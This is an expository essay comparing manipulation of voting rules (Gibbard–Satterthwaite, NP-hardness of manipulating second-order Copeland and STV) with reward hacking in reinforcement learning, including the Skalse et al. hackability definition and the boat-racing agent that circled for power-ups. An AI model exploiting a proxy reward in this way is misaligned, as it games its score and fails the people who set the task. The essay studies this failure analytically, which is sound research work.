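# Computational hardness as a protection against strategic voters and reward-exploiting AI

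## Manipulable voting rules and hackable rewards

A voting rule is a procedure that takes every voter's ranking of the candidates and returns a winner. Voting theorists have known since the 1970s that every reasonable rule for three or more candidates sometimes lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed choosing a rule under which finding a profitable false ballot takes an impractical amount of computation. People who train AI systems face a similar problem. They train a system to maximise a measurable score that only approximates what they want, and some behaviours raise the score while doing the job badly. When a trained system has not found any of those behaviours, its designers may be relying on the difficulty of the search, much as the 1989 proposal does.

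### Voting rules and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh illustrate the problem with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. They use the plurality rule, under which each voter's top choice gets a point and the candidate with the most points wins. Ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. Voter 1 ranks a first and voter 2 ranks b first. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a, and knows (or strongly suspects) how the other two will vote. If voter 3 votes honestly, each candidate gets one point and a, voter 3's least favorite, wins the tie-break. If voter 3 ranks b first instead, b wins by two points to one.

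Manipulation, in this literature, means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences in order to get a better outcome. The term implies no moral judgment, and many people would call voter 3 sensible. But Conitzer and Walsh give reasons to dislike manipulation. A candidate whom most voters like can lose because voters expect one another to abandon that candidate, and nobody then learns how popular the loser was. Voters who know less about the race cast less effective ballots than those who know more. Even if all voters manipulate equally well, they put effort into it that could have gone to something else.

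Plurality ignores everything below first place, so a rule that uses the full ranking might prevent manipulation. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia) gives a useful example for comparing the standard rules, in which a country of computer bits votes on how to store numbers. The options are big-endian (B), little-endian (L) and unary (U). Of 209 voters, 104 honestly rank L > B > U, 98 rank B > L > U, and 7 rank U > B > L.

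- Plurality counts first places only, so L wins with 104.
- Borda gives m − 1 points for first place among m candidates, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0; B wins with 307 points to L's 306.
- Copeland gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats in a head-to-head majority contest and half a point for each tie; B beats L by 105 to 104, beats U easily, and wins.
- Single transferable vote (STV) repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice; U drops out, its 7 ballots go to B, and B wins by 105 to 104.

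Three of the four rules elect B, but Borda does so by only one point, so L's supporters can easily change the result. If one of them moves B to the bottom of the ballot, B loses a point and ties with L, and if two do, L wins. In the story, all 104 do it, and all 98 of B's supporters move L to the bottom too. Their second-place points go to U, which wins with 216 points against 208 for L and 203 for B, although it is the true last choice of 202 of the 209 voters.

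A cleverer rule would not have saved them. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later proved what is now the central theorem of the subject. Take any rule that always returns exactly one winner, leaves nothing to chance, covers at least three candidates and accepts every possible ranking from every voter. Then at least one of these is true:

1. The rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's top choice always wins.
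2. Some candidate cannot win, whatever ballots the voters cast.
3. For some profile (a full list of all voters' rankings), some voter gets a better outcome by misreporting.

Hardly anyone would accept a rule of the first or second sort, which leaves manipulability.

Gibbard derived this from a more general result about games. A game form specifies the moves open to each player and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not how much the players like the outcomes. Gibbard showed that only trivial game forms guarantee every player a dominant strategy (a move that is best whatever the others do) no matter what the players' preferences are. A voting rule is a game form in which the moves are ballots. If voting honestly were always best, every voter would have a dominant strategy no matter what the voters' preferences were, which Gibbard's result rules out except in the trivial cases.

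The theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order. With two candidates, majority voting is safe from manipulation, because a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less. Bartholdi and colleagues omit the three-candidate condition when they state the theorem, which makes their version false. Now suppose the candidates lie along a line, such as a political spectrum, and every voter likes candidates less the further they lie from a favourite in either direction. Electing the median voter's favourite is then immune to manipulation. But organisers cannot make people's preferences fit that pattern, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that declaring all other ballots invalid just forces some voters to misreport.

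In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that involve a lottery. With unrestricted preferences, the only such rules immune to manipulation are random mixtures of rules in which at most one voter's ballot counts and rules in which at most two candidates can win. Two examples are electing the top choice on a randomly drawn ballot and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates. Few electorates would want either procedure, though neither is absurd. Some rules that return a set of winners also resist manipulation under certain assumptions about how voters compare sets, but the impossibility results apply again once the organisers add a step that picks one winner from the set.

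### P, NP and reductions

A would-be manipulator still has to work out which ranking to submit. With three candidates, Voter 3 had six rankings to consider. With m candidates there are m! rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 candidates. A computer that tried a billion ballots a second would need about 77 years to try them all, and nearly 500 million years for 25 candidates.

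Trying every ballot is therefore infeasible, but there is often a shortcut. Under plurality, the manipulator needs to test only one ballot, with the favoured candidate on top. Whether a given rule allows a shortcut is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the input.

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps it takes is at most polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, however long it takes to find. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and includes everything in P. A standard example of a problem in NP is the partition problem, which asks whether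 a given list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Finding such a split may take a long time, but checking a proposed one only requires adding up each group and comparing the sums.

The manipulation problem is to decide, given the rule, everyone else's votes and a favoured candidate, whether some ballot would make that candidate win. If the answer is yes, such a ballot is the evidence, and it can be checked by adding it to the other votes and running the rule. The problem is therefore in NP as long as the rule's winner can be computed quickly.

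Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions, which quickly translate instances of one problem into instances of another with the same answer. For example, one problem is to decide whether some of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 add up to 11. The four numbers total 29, and adding a fifth number, 29 − 2 × 11 = 7, brings the total to 36. The partition problem asks whether these five numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each group would have to sum to 18, so the numbers grouped with the 7 would have to sum to 11. Such a split exists, with 3, 8 and 7 in one group and 5 and 13 in the other. This method works for any list and any target up to half the total, and for a larger target one can ask about the numbers left over. A fast method for the partition problem would therefore also give a fast method for hitting targets, which means that partition is at least as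 hard.

To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into the new one, not the other way around. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and Bartholdi and colleagues, like most people in the field, took that failure as evidence that none exists.

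It is still only evidence, because whether P equals NP remained an open question in late November 2026. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), an explainer dated 21 November, lists solutions announced that year for two other million-dollar prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equation, but none for P versus NP. Two days later, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic on social media that AI could solve it. If someone proved that P equals NP and had a practical algorithm to go with the proof, NP-hardness would not protect any election.

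A second caution is that NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. Even if P and NP differ, it means only that every fast algorithm fails on some instances, and those instances may be rare. Faliszewski and Procaccia give the example of the partition problem, which is NP-complete but easy whenever the numbers on the list are reasonably small.

### Proxy rewards and hackability

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train AI systems. An agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to collect more of them. The policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Designers can rarely express what they want as a number, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true one. In a well-known case from a boat-racing game, the agent circled to collect power-ups and ignored the race.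 *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such failures into those where the score itself is flawed and those where the agent exploits a bug or an omission in its environment, though the boundary between them is fuzzy.

A formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be the value under the true reward and J₂ the value under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

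J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may tie policies that differ in true value, as long as it never reverses their order. The definition is also met in two uninteresting cases, when the proxy is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) and when it is equivalent to the true reward (it ranks all policies the same way).

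Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no plan that scores higher than another on the proxy has a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on it and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second plan has twice the true reward.

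Rounding off the details can go wrong in the same way. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is truly worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score more than the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but are truly worth less (2.5 against 3). Whether a proxy is hackable isn't obvious from looking at it.

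The robot in these examples has eight possible plans. If it can also choose among them at random, even the first proxy, which was safe for the eight plans alone, fails. One option is to clean the kitchen for certain, and another is to clean the attic one time in ten and otherwise do nothing. The first has a true value of 1 and the second 0.1, but the proxy gives the first 0 and the second 0.1.

That failure is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set, then a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. Containing an open set means, roughly, that the set includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities.

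The reason is geometrical. A policy can be described as a point whose coordinates are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its value is the sum of each count times the corresponding reward, so the true value and the proxy value are both linear functions of the point, and each increases fastest in one fixed direction. Let u₁ and u₂ be the unit vectors in these directions for the true and proxy values, with an angle θ between them. Openness allows a small step in any direction within the space of possible visit counts. A step along u₂ − u₁ raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ, unless θ is zero, in which case the two rewards rank all policies alike.

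The theorem still applies when we exclude policies that no sensible training run would produce. It covers both the set of policies within some small margin of the best achievable value and the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets have volume.

Finite sets of policies are different. Skalse and colleagues stated that on any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every true reward has some proxy that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory from faulty rewards to faulty models of the environment, adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them in the true order, reverse them or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The same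 is true of any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a line, because every reward then either ranks them by their position along it, in one direction or the other, or ties them all.

When the condition holds, a short proof gradually deforms the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking, and stops when two policies of different true value first become tied. The reward at that point has a new tie but no reversed rankings, so it is unhackable and not equivalent to the true reward. The extra condition ensures that some path of deformation never passes through a trivial reward.

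The finite case probably should not reassure designers much. The result has some application, because a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. But it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that the proxy a team has written, or trained from human judgements, is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable. Their remedies are to limit the set of possible policies, limit the optimisation, or stop optimising rewards altogether.

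Their definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. A reversal counts however small the loss of true value, and even if training would never find the better policy. Their example of such a policy is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

The impossibility theorem for rewards therefore leaves open the same practical question as Gibbard–Satterthwaite of whether anyone can find the exploit that the theorem proves to exist. Every acceptable voting rule has some profile in which a voter gains by casting a false ballot, but Gibbard–Satterthwaite does not show how many such profiles there are or give the voter a fast way to work out that ballot from the others. Similarly, almost any proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but this does not establish that a training run will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues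 write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

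## The original argument: a rule that is NP-hard to manipulate

Bartholdi and colleagues built their proposal on the gap between the existence of a profitable false ballot and a voter's ability to find it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To manipulate an election, a voter must find a ballot that produces the desired winner.
2. Under some reasonable voting rules, finding such a ballot is NP-hard.
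3. NP-hard problems are hard to solve in practice.
4. An election under one of these rules may therefore go unmanipulated, although the rule is manipulable in principle.

The argument's only theorem is that the search is NP-hard. The claim that NP-hard problems are hard in practice is based on experience, and most of the later problems with the argument come from that claim.

The argument assumes that the manipulator already knows every other ballot. Real voters know far less, but the assumption is deliberate. Endriss (2009) explains in *Complexity of Voting* that if the problem is intractable even for someone so well informed, the rule's protection is all the stronger. Faliszewski and Procaccia warn, however, that a voter who knows less may settle for a ballot that will probably help, which could be easier to find than one that is certain to.

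The manipulation problem is to decide whether a winning ballot exists. If this is hard, finding a winning ballot is hard too, because anyone with a fast way to find one could solve the problem by looking for a ballot and checking whether it works. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a voter who just wants the best achievable outcome can solve the problem for each candidate in turn.

An easy way to make a rule hard to manipulate is to make its winner hard to compute. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to beat every rival head to head. In another 1989 paper, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that it is NP-complete to check whether a given number of swaps is enough for a candidate. Few organisers would accept a rule whose winner could take too long to compute. The 1989 proposal therefore requires a rule whose winner a computer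 can find in polynomial time, while the manipulator's problem stays NP-hard.

### The greedy algorithm

The first result in the paper counts against its proposal to use computational hardness as a protection. Under most familiar voting rules, a short procedure finds a ballot that elects the manipulator's preferred candidate whenever such a ballot exists.

The manipulator puts the favoured candidate, p, in first place and then fills the other places from the top down. At each place, the manipulator puts any remaining candidate who can go there without stopping p from winning, and gives up if there is none. Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy because it takes any option that works now and never revises an earlier choice.

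Take a Borda election with four candidates, where first place is worth 3 points. Four voters have cast these ballots, best candidate first:

- x p y z
- x y p z
- p z x y
- z y x p

A fifth voter's true ranking is p x y z. Suppose that a tie counts as a defeat for p, as it does in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026). The fifth voter puts p first, which brings p to 9 points. Putting x second would bring x to 10, so the voter puts y second, which brings y to only 7. Putting x third would bring x to 9 and tie with p, so the voter puts z third, which brings z to 6, and puts x last.

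| Candidate | Points from the other four ballots | Total with the honest ballot p x y z | Total with the greedy ballot p y z x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| p | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| y | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| z | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The honest ballot elects x by 10 points to 9. The greedy ballot ranks x, the voter's second choice, last and elects p by 9 to 8. According to Singh and de Raaij, Borda answered complaints about this weakness in the 18th century by saying, "My rule is intended for honest men!"

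With m candidates, the procedure tests at most m(m − 1)/2 placements. For 20 candidates, that is at most 190 tests, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that an early choice in this short-sighted method never blocks a good ballot later on, provided the rule gives each candidate a score with two properties. The first is that the candidate with the highest score wins. The second is monotonicity, which means that a candidate's score must not fall if the set of candidates the manipulator ranks below that candidate grows or stays the same.

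Monotonicity implies that if two ballots put the same set of candidates below y, then y scores the same on both, whatever the order within that set. So when the manipulator puts y in the next free place, this fixes y's final score, because every candidate still unplaced will end up below y. The score of p is known from the start and is as high as this voter can make it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure gets stuck with some candidates unplaced, even though a winning ballot exists. Let u be the unplaced candidate ranked highest on the winning ballot. If the manipulator put u in the next free place, only the other unplaced candidates would be below u, all of whom are also below u on the winning ballot. So u would score no more than on the winning ballot, while p, in first place, would score at least as much. Since p beats u on the winning ballot, u could have taken the next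 place without harming p, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure was stuck.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland have both properties. So does maximin, which scores each candidate by the number of supporters in that candidate's worst head-to-head contest. Complicated scoring, such as a mix of these rules, is not enough to make manipulation hard. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a score that adds a third of the Borda count, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score, which the greedy algorithm manipulates just as easily.

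### Second-order Copeland

The greedy algorithm fails on second-order Copeland, a rule that came from chess. Copeland's rule counts head-to-head victories and often produces ties. Second-order Copeland breaks these ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the rivals each candidate has beaten, so a victory over a strong opponent counts for more than a victory over a weak one. The international and United States chess federations used this tie-break or close variants of it. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulation is NP-hard both with the second-order score alone and with Copeland's rule using that score as a tie-break.

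The rule has other desirable properties, and its winner is easy to compute. It treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, elects any candidate who beats every other head to head, and never elects someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival. If two candidates are still tied on the second-order score, a fixed order of candidates can break the tie. The rule then always elects exactly one winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it directly, but it no longer treats the candidates quite alike.

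The second-order score is not monotone. Suppose p has beaten candidate a, a rival q has beaten candidate b, and a and b are tied before the manipulator votes. The manipulator ranks p first. If the manipulator then ranks a above b, a wins one more contest, which adds a point to p's second-order score. Ranking b above a adds the point to q's score instead. The set of candidates below p is the same either way, so the manipulator cannot work out p's score from that set, and the greedy algorithm fails because it depends on doing so.

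Even support for p can backfire by helping p's rivals. If the manipulator's vote lets p beat one more opponent, p's Copeland score rises, and so does the second-order score of every rival who beats p.

Bartholdi and colleagues wrote that such effects force the manipulator to consider exponentially many rankings. Their proof does not show this, because NP-hardness does not rule out methods that discard most rankings without examining them.

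### Turning a logic problem into an election

To prove that manipulating the rule is NP-hard, Bartholdi and colleagues translated a known hard problem into the manipulator's problem. They started from satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true. In the version they used, the formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not-X₂ or X₃". Each clause contains three different variables, some of which may be negated, and each variable appears in exactly four clauses. The formula is true if every clause contains at least one true item. This restricted problem, which Tovey wrote about in 1984, is NP-complete.

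The translation uses a round-robin tournament with a few contests still to play. Each variable has two candidates, one for the variable and one for its negation, which Bartholdi and colleagues call literals. There is also one candidate for each clause, plus the favoured candidate p. The only undecided contests are between the two literals of each variable, such as X₁ and not-X₁, and the loser of each contest counts as true.

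About 30 extra candidates per clause serve as padding. Their results adjust everyone's scores so that the following hold:

- However the undecided contests turn out, p and all the clause candidates tie for first place on the ordinary Copeland score, so the second-order score decides the winner.
- The second-order score of p does not depend on the undecided contests.
- Each clause candidate is exactly 3 points behind p on the second-order score.
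- Among the literal candidates, each clause candidate has beaten only the three that appear in its clause.
- Nobody except a clause candidate can catch p.

The candidate for the clause "X₁ or not-X₂ or X₃" has beaten the literal candidates X₁, not-X₂ and X₃, and gains a point for each of them that wins its remaining contest. It needs all three points to tie with p. Since the loser of each contest counts as true, the clause candidate ties with p exactly when X₁, not-X₂ and X₃ are all false, which is when the clause is false. So p wins outright exactly when every clause is true, and finding results that make p the sole winner is the same task as satisfying the formula.

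The argument also has a consequence for chess tournaments. If tie-breaks will decide the winner, a team may find it hard to work out which results would make its player win, even when only the last round remains.

Bartholdi and colleagues then replaced the tournament with voters. They started with pairs of voters whose rankings are exact opposites, which ties every head-to-head contest. They arranged the pairs so that for any two candidates, some voter ranks them next to each other at the bottom. Swapping the two on that ballot gives the candidate who moves up a two-vote lead over the other and changes no other contest. Making one such swap for each decided contest reproduces the tournament, and the undecided contests stay tied.

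One more voter, the manipulator, now casts a ballot. It cannot overturn a lead of two votes, so it affects only the tied contests. No candidate is in more than one of those, so the manipulator can choose the winner of each independently by ranking that candidate above the other. Choosing a ballot therefore amounts to choosing true or false for every variable. A fast method for finding a ballot that elects p would also be a fast method for satisfiability.

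This shows that it is hard to find out whether p can win, but manipulation means gaining by a false ballot, and p might have won with an honest one. The paper closes this gap by specifying the manipulator's true preferences. The manipulator ranks p first, the first clause candidate second, and next the three literal candidates whom that clause candidate has beaten. An honest ballot helps all three literal candidates win their contests, so the first clause candidate draws level with p and wins on the final tie-break. The manipulator prefers only p to this winner, and so can gain only by electing p with a false ballot. Finding out whether such a ballot exists means finding out whether the formula is satisfiable.

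The proof uses very large elections. A formula with 60 variables has about 10¹⁸ possible assignments of true and false, a little under half the number of rankings of 20 candidates. The proof turns this formula into an election with 2,602 candidates and about 6.8 million voters. Smaller elections may be just as hard to manipulate, but the proof does not show this.

### Bartholdi and Orlin on the single transferable vote

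Second-order Copeland is a tie-breaking rule used in chess, and few voters knew of it. Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin obtained the same result for STV, which some countries use in public elections. They proved that it is NP-complete for one voter to determine whether any ballot they could cast would elect a favoured candidate, even when there is only one seat to fill.

STV has no fixed score that the greedy algorithm could track. Ranking a weak candidate above a strong one may help the weak candidate survive another round, which can change who is eliminated next and which candidates receive the eliminated candidate's votes. The effect of any one position on the ballot depends on the rest of the ballot.

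The proof, as Endriss outlines it, starts from the 3-Cover problem, which asks whether some sets in a collection of three-item sets cover every item without overlapping. With the items 1 to 6 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is yes, because the first and last sets together include each item exactly once. Bartholdi and Orlin turned m sets and n items into an election with 5m + n + 3 candidates, or 24 in this example. The other voters' ballots ensure that one of two candidates will win. To keep the unwanted one from collecting transferred votes, a list of other candidates has to stay in the race. Whether they do depends on the manipulator's ranking, and the rankings that work correspond to solutions of 3-Cover.

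Under STV, a candidate can lose an election by moving up on some ballots, which many people regard as a serious defect. Bartholdi and Orlin proved that recognising when this has happened is also NP-complete, and they suggested that the defect is less threatening if voters cannot easily find and exploit it.

Few rules turned out to have this resistance. When Faliszewski and Procaccia surveyed the field in 2010, they could name only one other natural rule, ranked pairs, that had been proved NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh later added two elimination versions of Borda.

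Whether difficulty deters anyone also depends on how much a false ballot is worth. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) treat computation as one of the burdens of manipulating and ask what the voter gains. They measure the gain by how many extra copies of a voter's true ballot it would take to always do at least as well as that voter's best lie. In the Borda example above, one more copy of p x y z only ties p with x at 12 points each, and a second elects p by 15 to 14, so the lie was worth two honest votes. For Borda with m candidates the worst case is m − 2, so with four candidates no lie is worth more than two honest votes. For STV with a single seat and n voters, the worst case is n − 1.

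With five candidates and 10,000 voters, a false ballot can be worth at most 3 extra honest votes under Borda, which the greedy algorithm manipulates almost instantly, and as many as 9,999 under STV, which is NP-hard to manipulate. These are worst cases, and most false ballots achieve much less. But a voter or party with a lot to gain will put more effort into finding an effective false ballot, so hardness alone is a poor guide to how much manipulation to expect.

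### The authors' caveats

Bartholdi and colleagues compared their aim with that of cryptography, where a message should be easy for the intended reader to decipher and hard for everyone else. They wanted a voting rule to be "dependably hard to abuse", as a cipher must be, but acknowledged that they had proved only worst-case hardness. They thought dependable hardness could not be proved with the complexity theory of their day, so they relied instead on practical experience, which they took to confirm that NP-hard problems are difficult.

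Experience is a weak substitute here because a manipulator can tolerate failure. An engineer with an NP-hard scheduling problem may need a good answer every time, but a manipulator whose search fails can vote honestly and lose only the effort. A method that succeeds in half of all elections would be very useful to a manipulator, and NP-hardness does not rule out such a method.

Bartholdi and colleagues end the paper with a list of objections, most of which they concede. Real elections might be too small for exponential growth to deter manipulation, or voters' preferences might have some special structure that makes manipulation easy to recognise. They regard both as empirical questions. They also agree that good heuristics, which usually work but carry no guarantee, would make their idea less useful in practice, and they encourage others to look for some. Researchers did, and Walsh (2010),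 in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, found that the manipulation problem for a single voter under STV was easy to solve in almost every election he tried.

Ordinary political elections usually have few candidates, so a manipulator can try every possible ballot, whatever the voting rule, as long as the winner is easy to compute. A computer testing a billion ballots a second would get through the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten candidates in less than a hundredth of a second, and all the rankings of fifteen candidates in about 22 minutes. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) generalizes this by noting that for any fixed number of candidates, manipulation by a single voter cannot be computationally hard. The 1989 and 1991 theorems therefore concern elections in which the number of candidates grows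 without limit. They offer no protection in a race among five politicians, though they may be relevant to a vote among hundreds of web pages or software plans.

### Is Gibbard–Satterthwaite a worst-case theorem too?

One objection on the list was that very few elections might be manipulable. Bartholdi and colleagues agreed that this was possible, but replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not show how many elections are manipulable. Their own theorem shows that some of these elections are hard to manipulate, but not how many, and they wrote that it has exactly the same weakness as Gibbard–Satterthwaite.

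The parallel is sound within limits. No single election is hard by itself, because a program could have the right ballot for that election built in. But if P and NP differ, every fast method for finding ballots misses a winning ballot in some elections, and those elections are manipulable by definition. Both theorems therefore show that something happens in at least some elections. The parallel is a fair answer to a critic who cites Gibbard–Satterthwaite as proof that real elections are full of manipulation.

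As a defence of the voting rule, though, the reply fails, because one bad case is enough to justify a warning about manipulation, while a protection against it has to work in ordinary cases. The two weaknesses therefore do not cancel out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 elections are manipulable, and that a fast method finds the right ballot in 99 of those 100. This is consistent with both theorems, yet the hardness would have protected only one election. To offset the rule's manipulability, the search would have to fail in most of the elections in which a voter could gain, and the 1989 paper contains no result showing that it does.

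Later work ended the parallel by strengthening Gibbard–Satterthwaite but not the hardness results. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) proved a stronger version of the theorem, which bounds how many elections are manipulable, at least when there are four or more candidates and voters' rankings are random. They concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". After two decades of research on hardness, Faliszewski and Procaccia knew of no reasonable rule that is usually hard to manipulate, and the evidence they reviewed suggested that there isn't one.

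## When the hardness appears, disappears or is built in

The theorems for second-order Copeland and STV apply to elections with a single manipulator, equally weighted votes and no limit on the number of candidates. Changing any of these conditions can make an easily manipulated rule hard to manipulate, or the reverse.

Fixing the number of candidates removes the hardness for a single voter, who can try every ballot. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) pointed out in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that the same is true for a coalition (a group of voters who choose their ballots together), as long as all votes count equally. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so 100 voters can fill in their ballots in 6¹⁰⁰ (about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷) ways. But the result depends only on how many of them choose each ranking, which leaves 96,560,646 cases to check. For m candidates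 and a coalition of k voters, the number of cases is the binomial coefficient C(k + m! − 1, m! − 1). When m is fixed, this is a polynomial in k, so the manipulation problem is in P for any rule whose winner is quick to compute.

The number of cases to check can be enormous even when it grows only polynomially. With four candidates, the polynomial has degree 23, and a coalition of 100 voters has about 5 × 10²⁴ cases to check, which would take 160 million years at a billion cases a second. Such a coalition needs a better method than enumeration, but NP-hardness no longer gives any reason to think none exists.

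### Two manipulators instead of one

If the number of candidates can grow, adding a second manipulator can make an easy rule hard to manipulate. Under Borda, the greedy algorithm solves the problem for one voter, but Conitzer and Walsh report that it is NP-hard for two voters acting together.

The difficulty comes from having to coordinate more than one ballot. Suppose two manipulators both rank p first, and each of the rivals x, y and z can then gain at most 2 points without overtaking p. Each manipulator has 2, 1 and 0 points left to give. If both vote p x y z, x gains 4 points and beats p. If one votes p x y z and the other p z y x, every rival gains exactly 2. A lone manipulator can give the most points to the rival furthest behind, but two manipulators have to coordinate their rankings so that each rival's combined gain stays within its limit. Nobody has found a fast method that always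 does this when there are many rivals.

Researchers first found this jump between one manipulator and two in the Copeland rule, though it depends on how the rule scores tied contests. Maximin has the same jump.

In practice, computational hardness is only a small obstacle to manipulating a Borda election. *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011) describes a greedy method by Zuckerman and colleagues that needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. The hard part is therefore telling whether, say, 20 manipulators are enough or 21 are needed, and a party that can recruit one more supporter does not have to solve that problem.

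### Weighted votes and the veto rule

Shareholder meetings and some parliaments give voters different weights, and a vote of weight k counts as k identical votes. The counting argument above then fails because it matters which member of a coalition casts which ballot. A coalition of 100 members with different weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of ballots even if each member chooses between only two. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that a weighted coalition's problem is NP-complete with just three candidates under Borda and STV, and with four under Copeland and maximin.

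The veto rule has one of the simplest proofs. Under this rule, each ballot counts against the candidate it ranks last, and the candidate with the least weight against it wins. Conitzer and Walsh translate the partition problem into a veto election. The partition problem starts with whole numbers w₁, …, wₙ that have an even sum W. The election has three candidates, a, b and c, and the coalition wants a to win.

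- One voter outside the coalition has weight W − 1 and ranks a last.
- For each number wᵢ, the coalition has one member of weight 2wᵢ.

Suppose the numbers split into two groups that each add up to W/2. If the members in one group rank b last and the members in the other rank c last, then b and c each have a weight of W against them, while a has W − 1, so a wins.

Now suppose no such split exists. However the coalition votes, either b or c is ranked last by members whose numbers add up to less than W/2. That sum is at most W/2 − 1, because the numbers are whole. The weight against that candidate is then at most W − 2, which is less than the W − 1 against a, so a loses. The coalition can therefore elect a exactly when the numbers split evenly. The tie-breaking rule doesn't matter, because a never ties for first place.

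For example, the numbers 3, 5, 7, 8 and 13 add up to 36. The coalition members' weights are double these numbers (6, 10, 14, 16 and 26), and the outside voter, who ranks a last, has weight 35. If the members with weights 6, 14 and 16 rank b last and the other two rank c last, a wins with a weight of 35 against it and 36 against each rival. If we change the 7 to a 9, the total is 38 and no group adds up to 19. The closest split is 18 and 20, which puts a weight of 36 against one rival and 40 against the other. The outside voter now has weight 37, so a loses by one.

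This hardness depends on large weights. The coalition can go through its members one at a time and list every total weight that the members so far could put against b. The number of ways to vote doubles with each member, but many of them give the same total, so the list never has more entries than the coalition's total weight plus one. For 100 members with weights of up to 1,000, the list has at most 100,001 entries. This method, called dynamic programming, becomes impractical only when the weights are extremely large, because a 100-digit weight takes one line to write down but could require a list of about 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

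Real weights are much smaller than that. If a company had five billion shares with one vote each, a computer could store the list as five billion bits, or about 600 megabytes. So this proof gives shareholders little protection, at least under the veto rule with three candidates.

The next table gives some of the results Conitzer and Walsh collect. In the two columns for equal votes, the number of candidates can grow. "Hard" means NP-complete, and "easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

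| Rule | One manipulator, equal votes | Two manipulators, equal votes | Weighted coalition, three candidates | Weighted coalition, four candidates | Weighted coalition blocking a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Veto | easy | easy | hard | hard | easy |
| Borda | easy | hard | hard | hard | easy |
| Maximin | easy | hard | easy | hard | easy |
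| STV | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |

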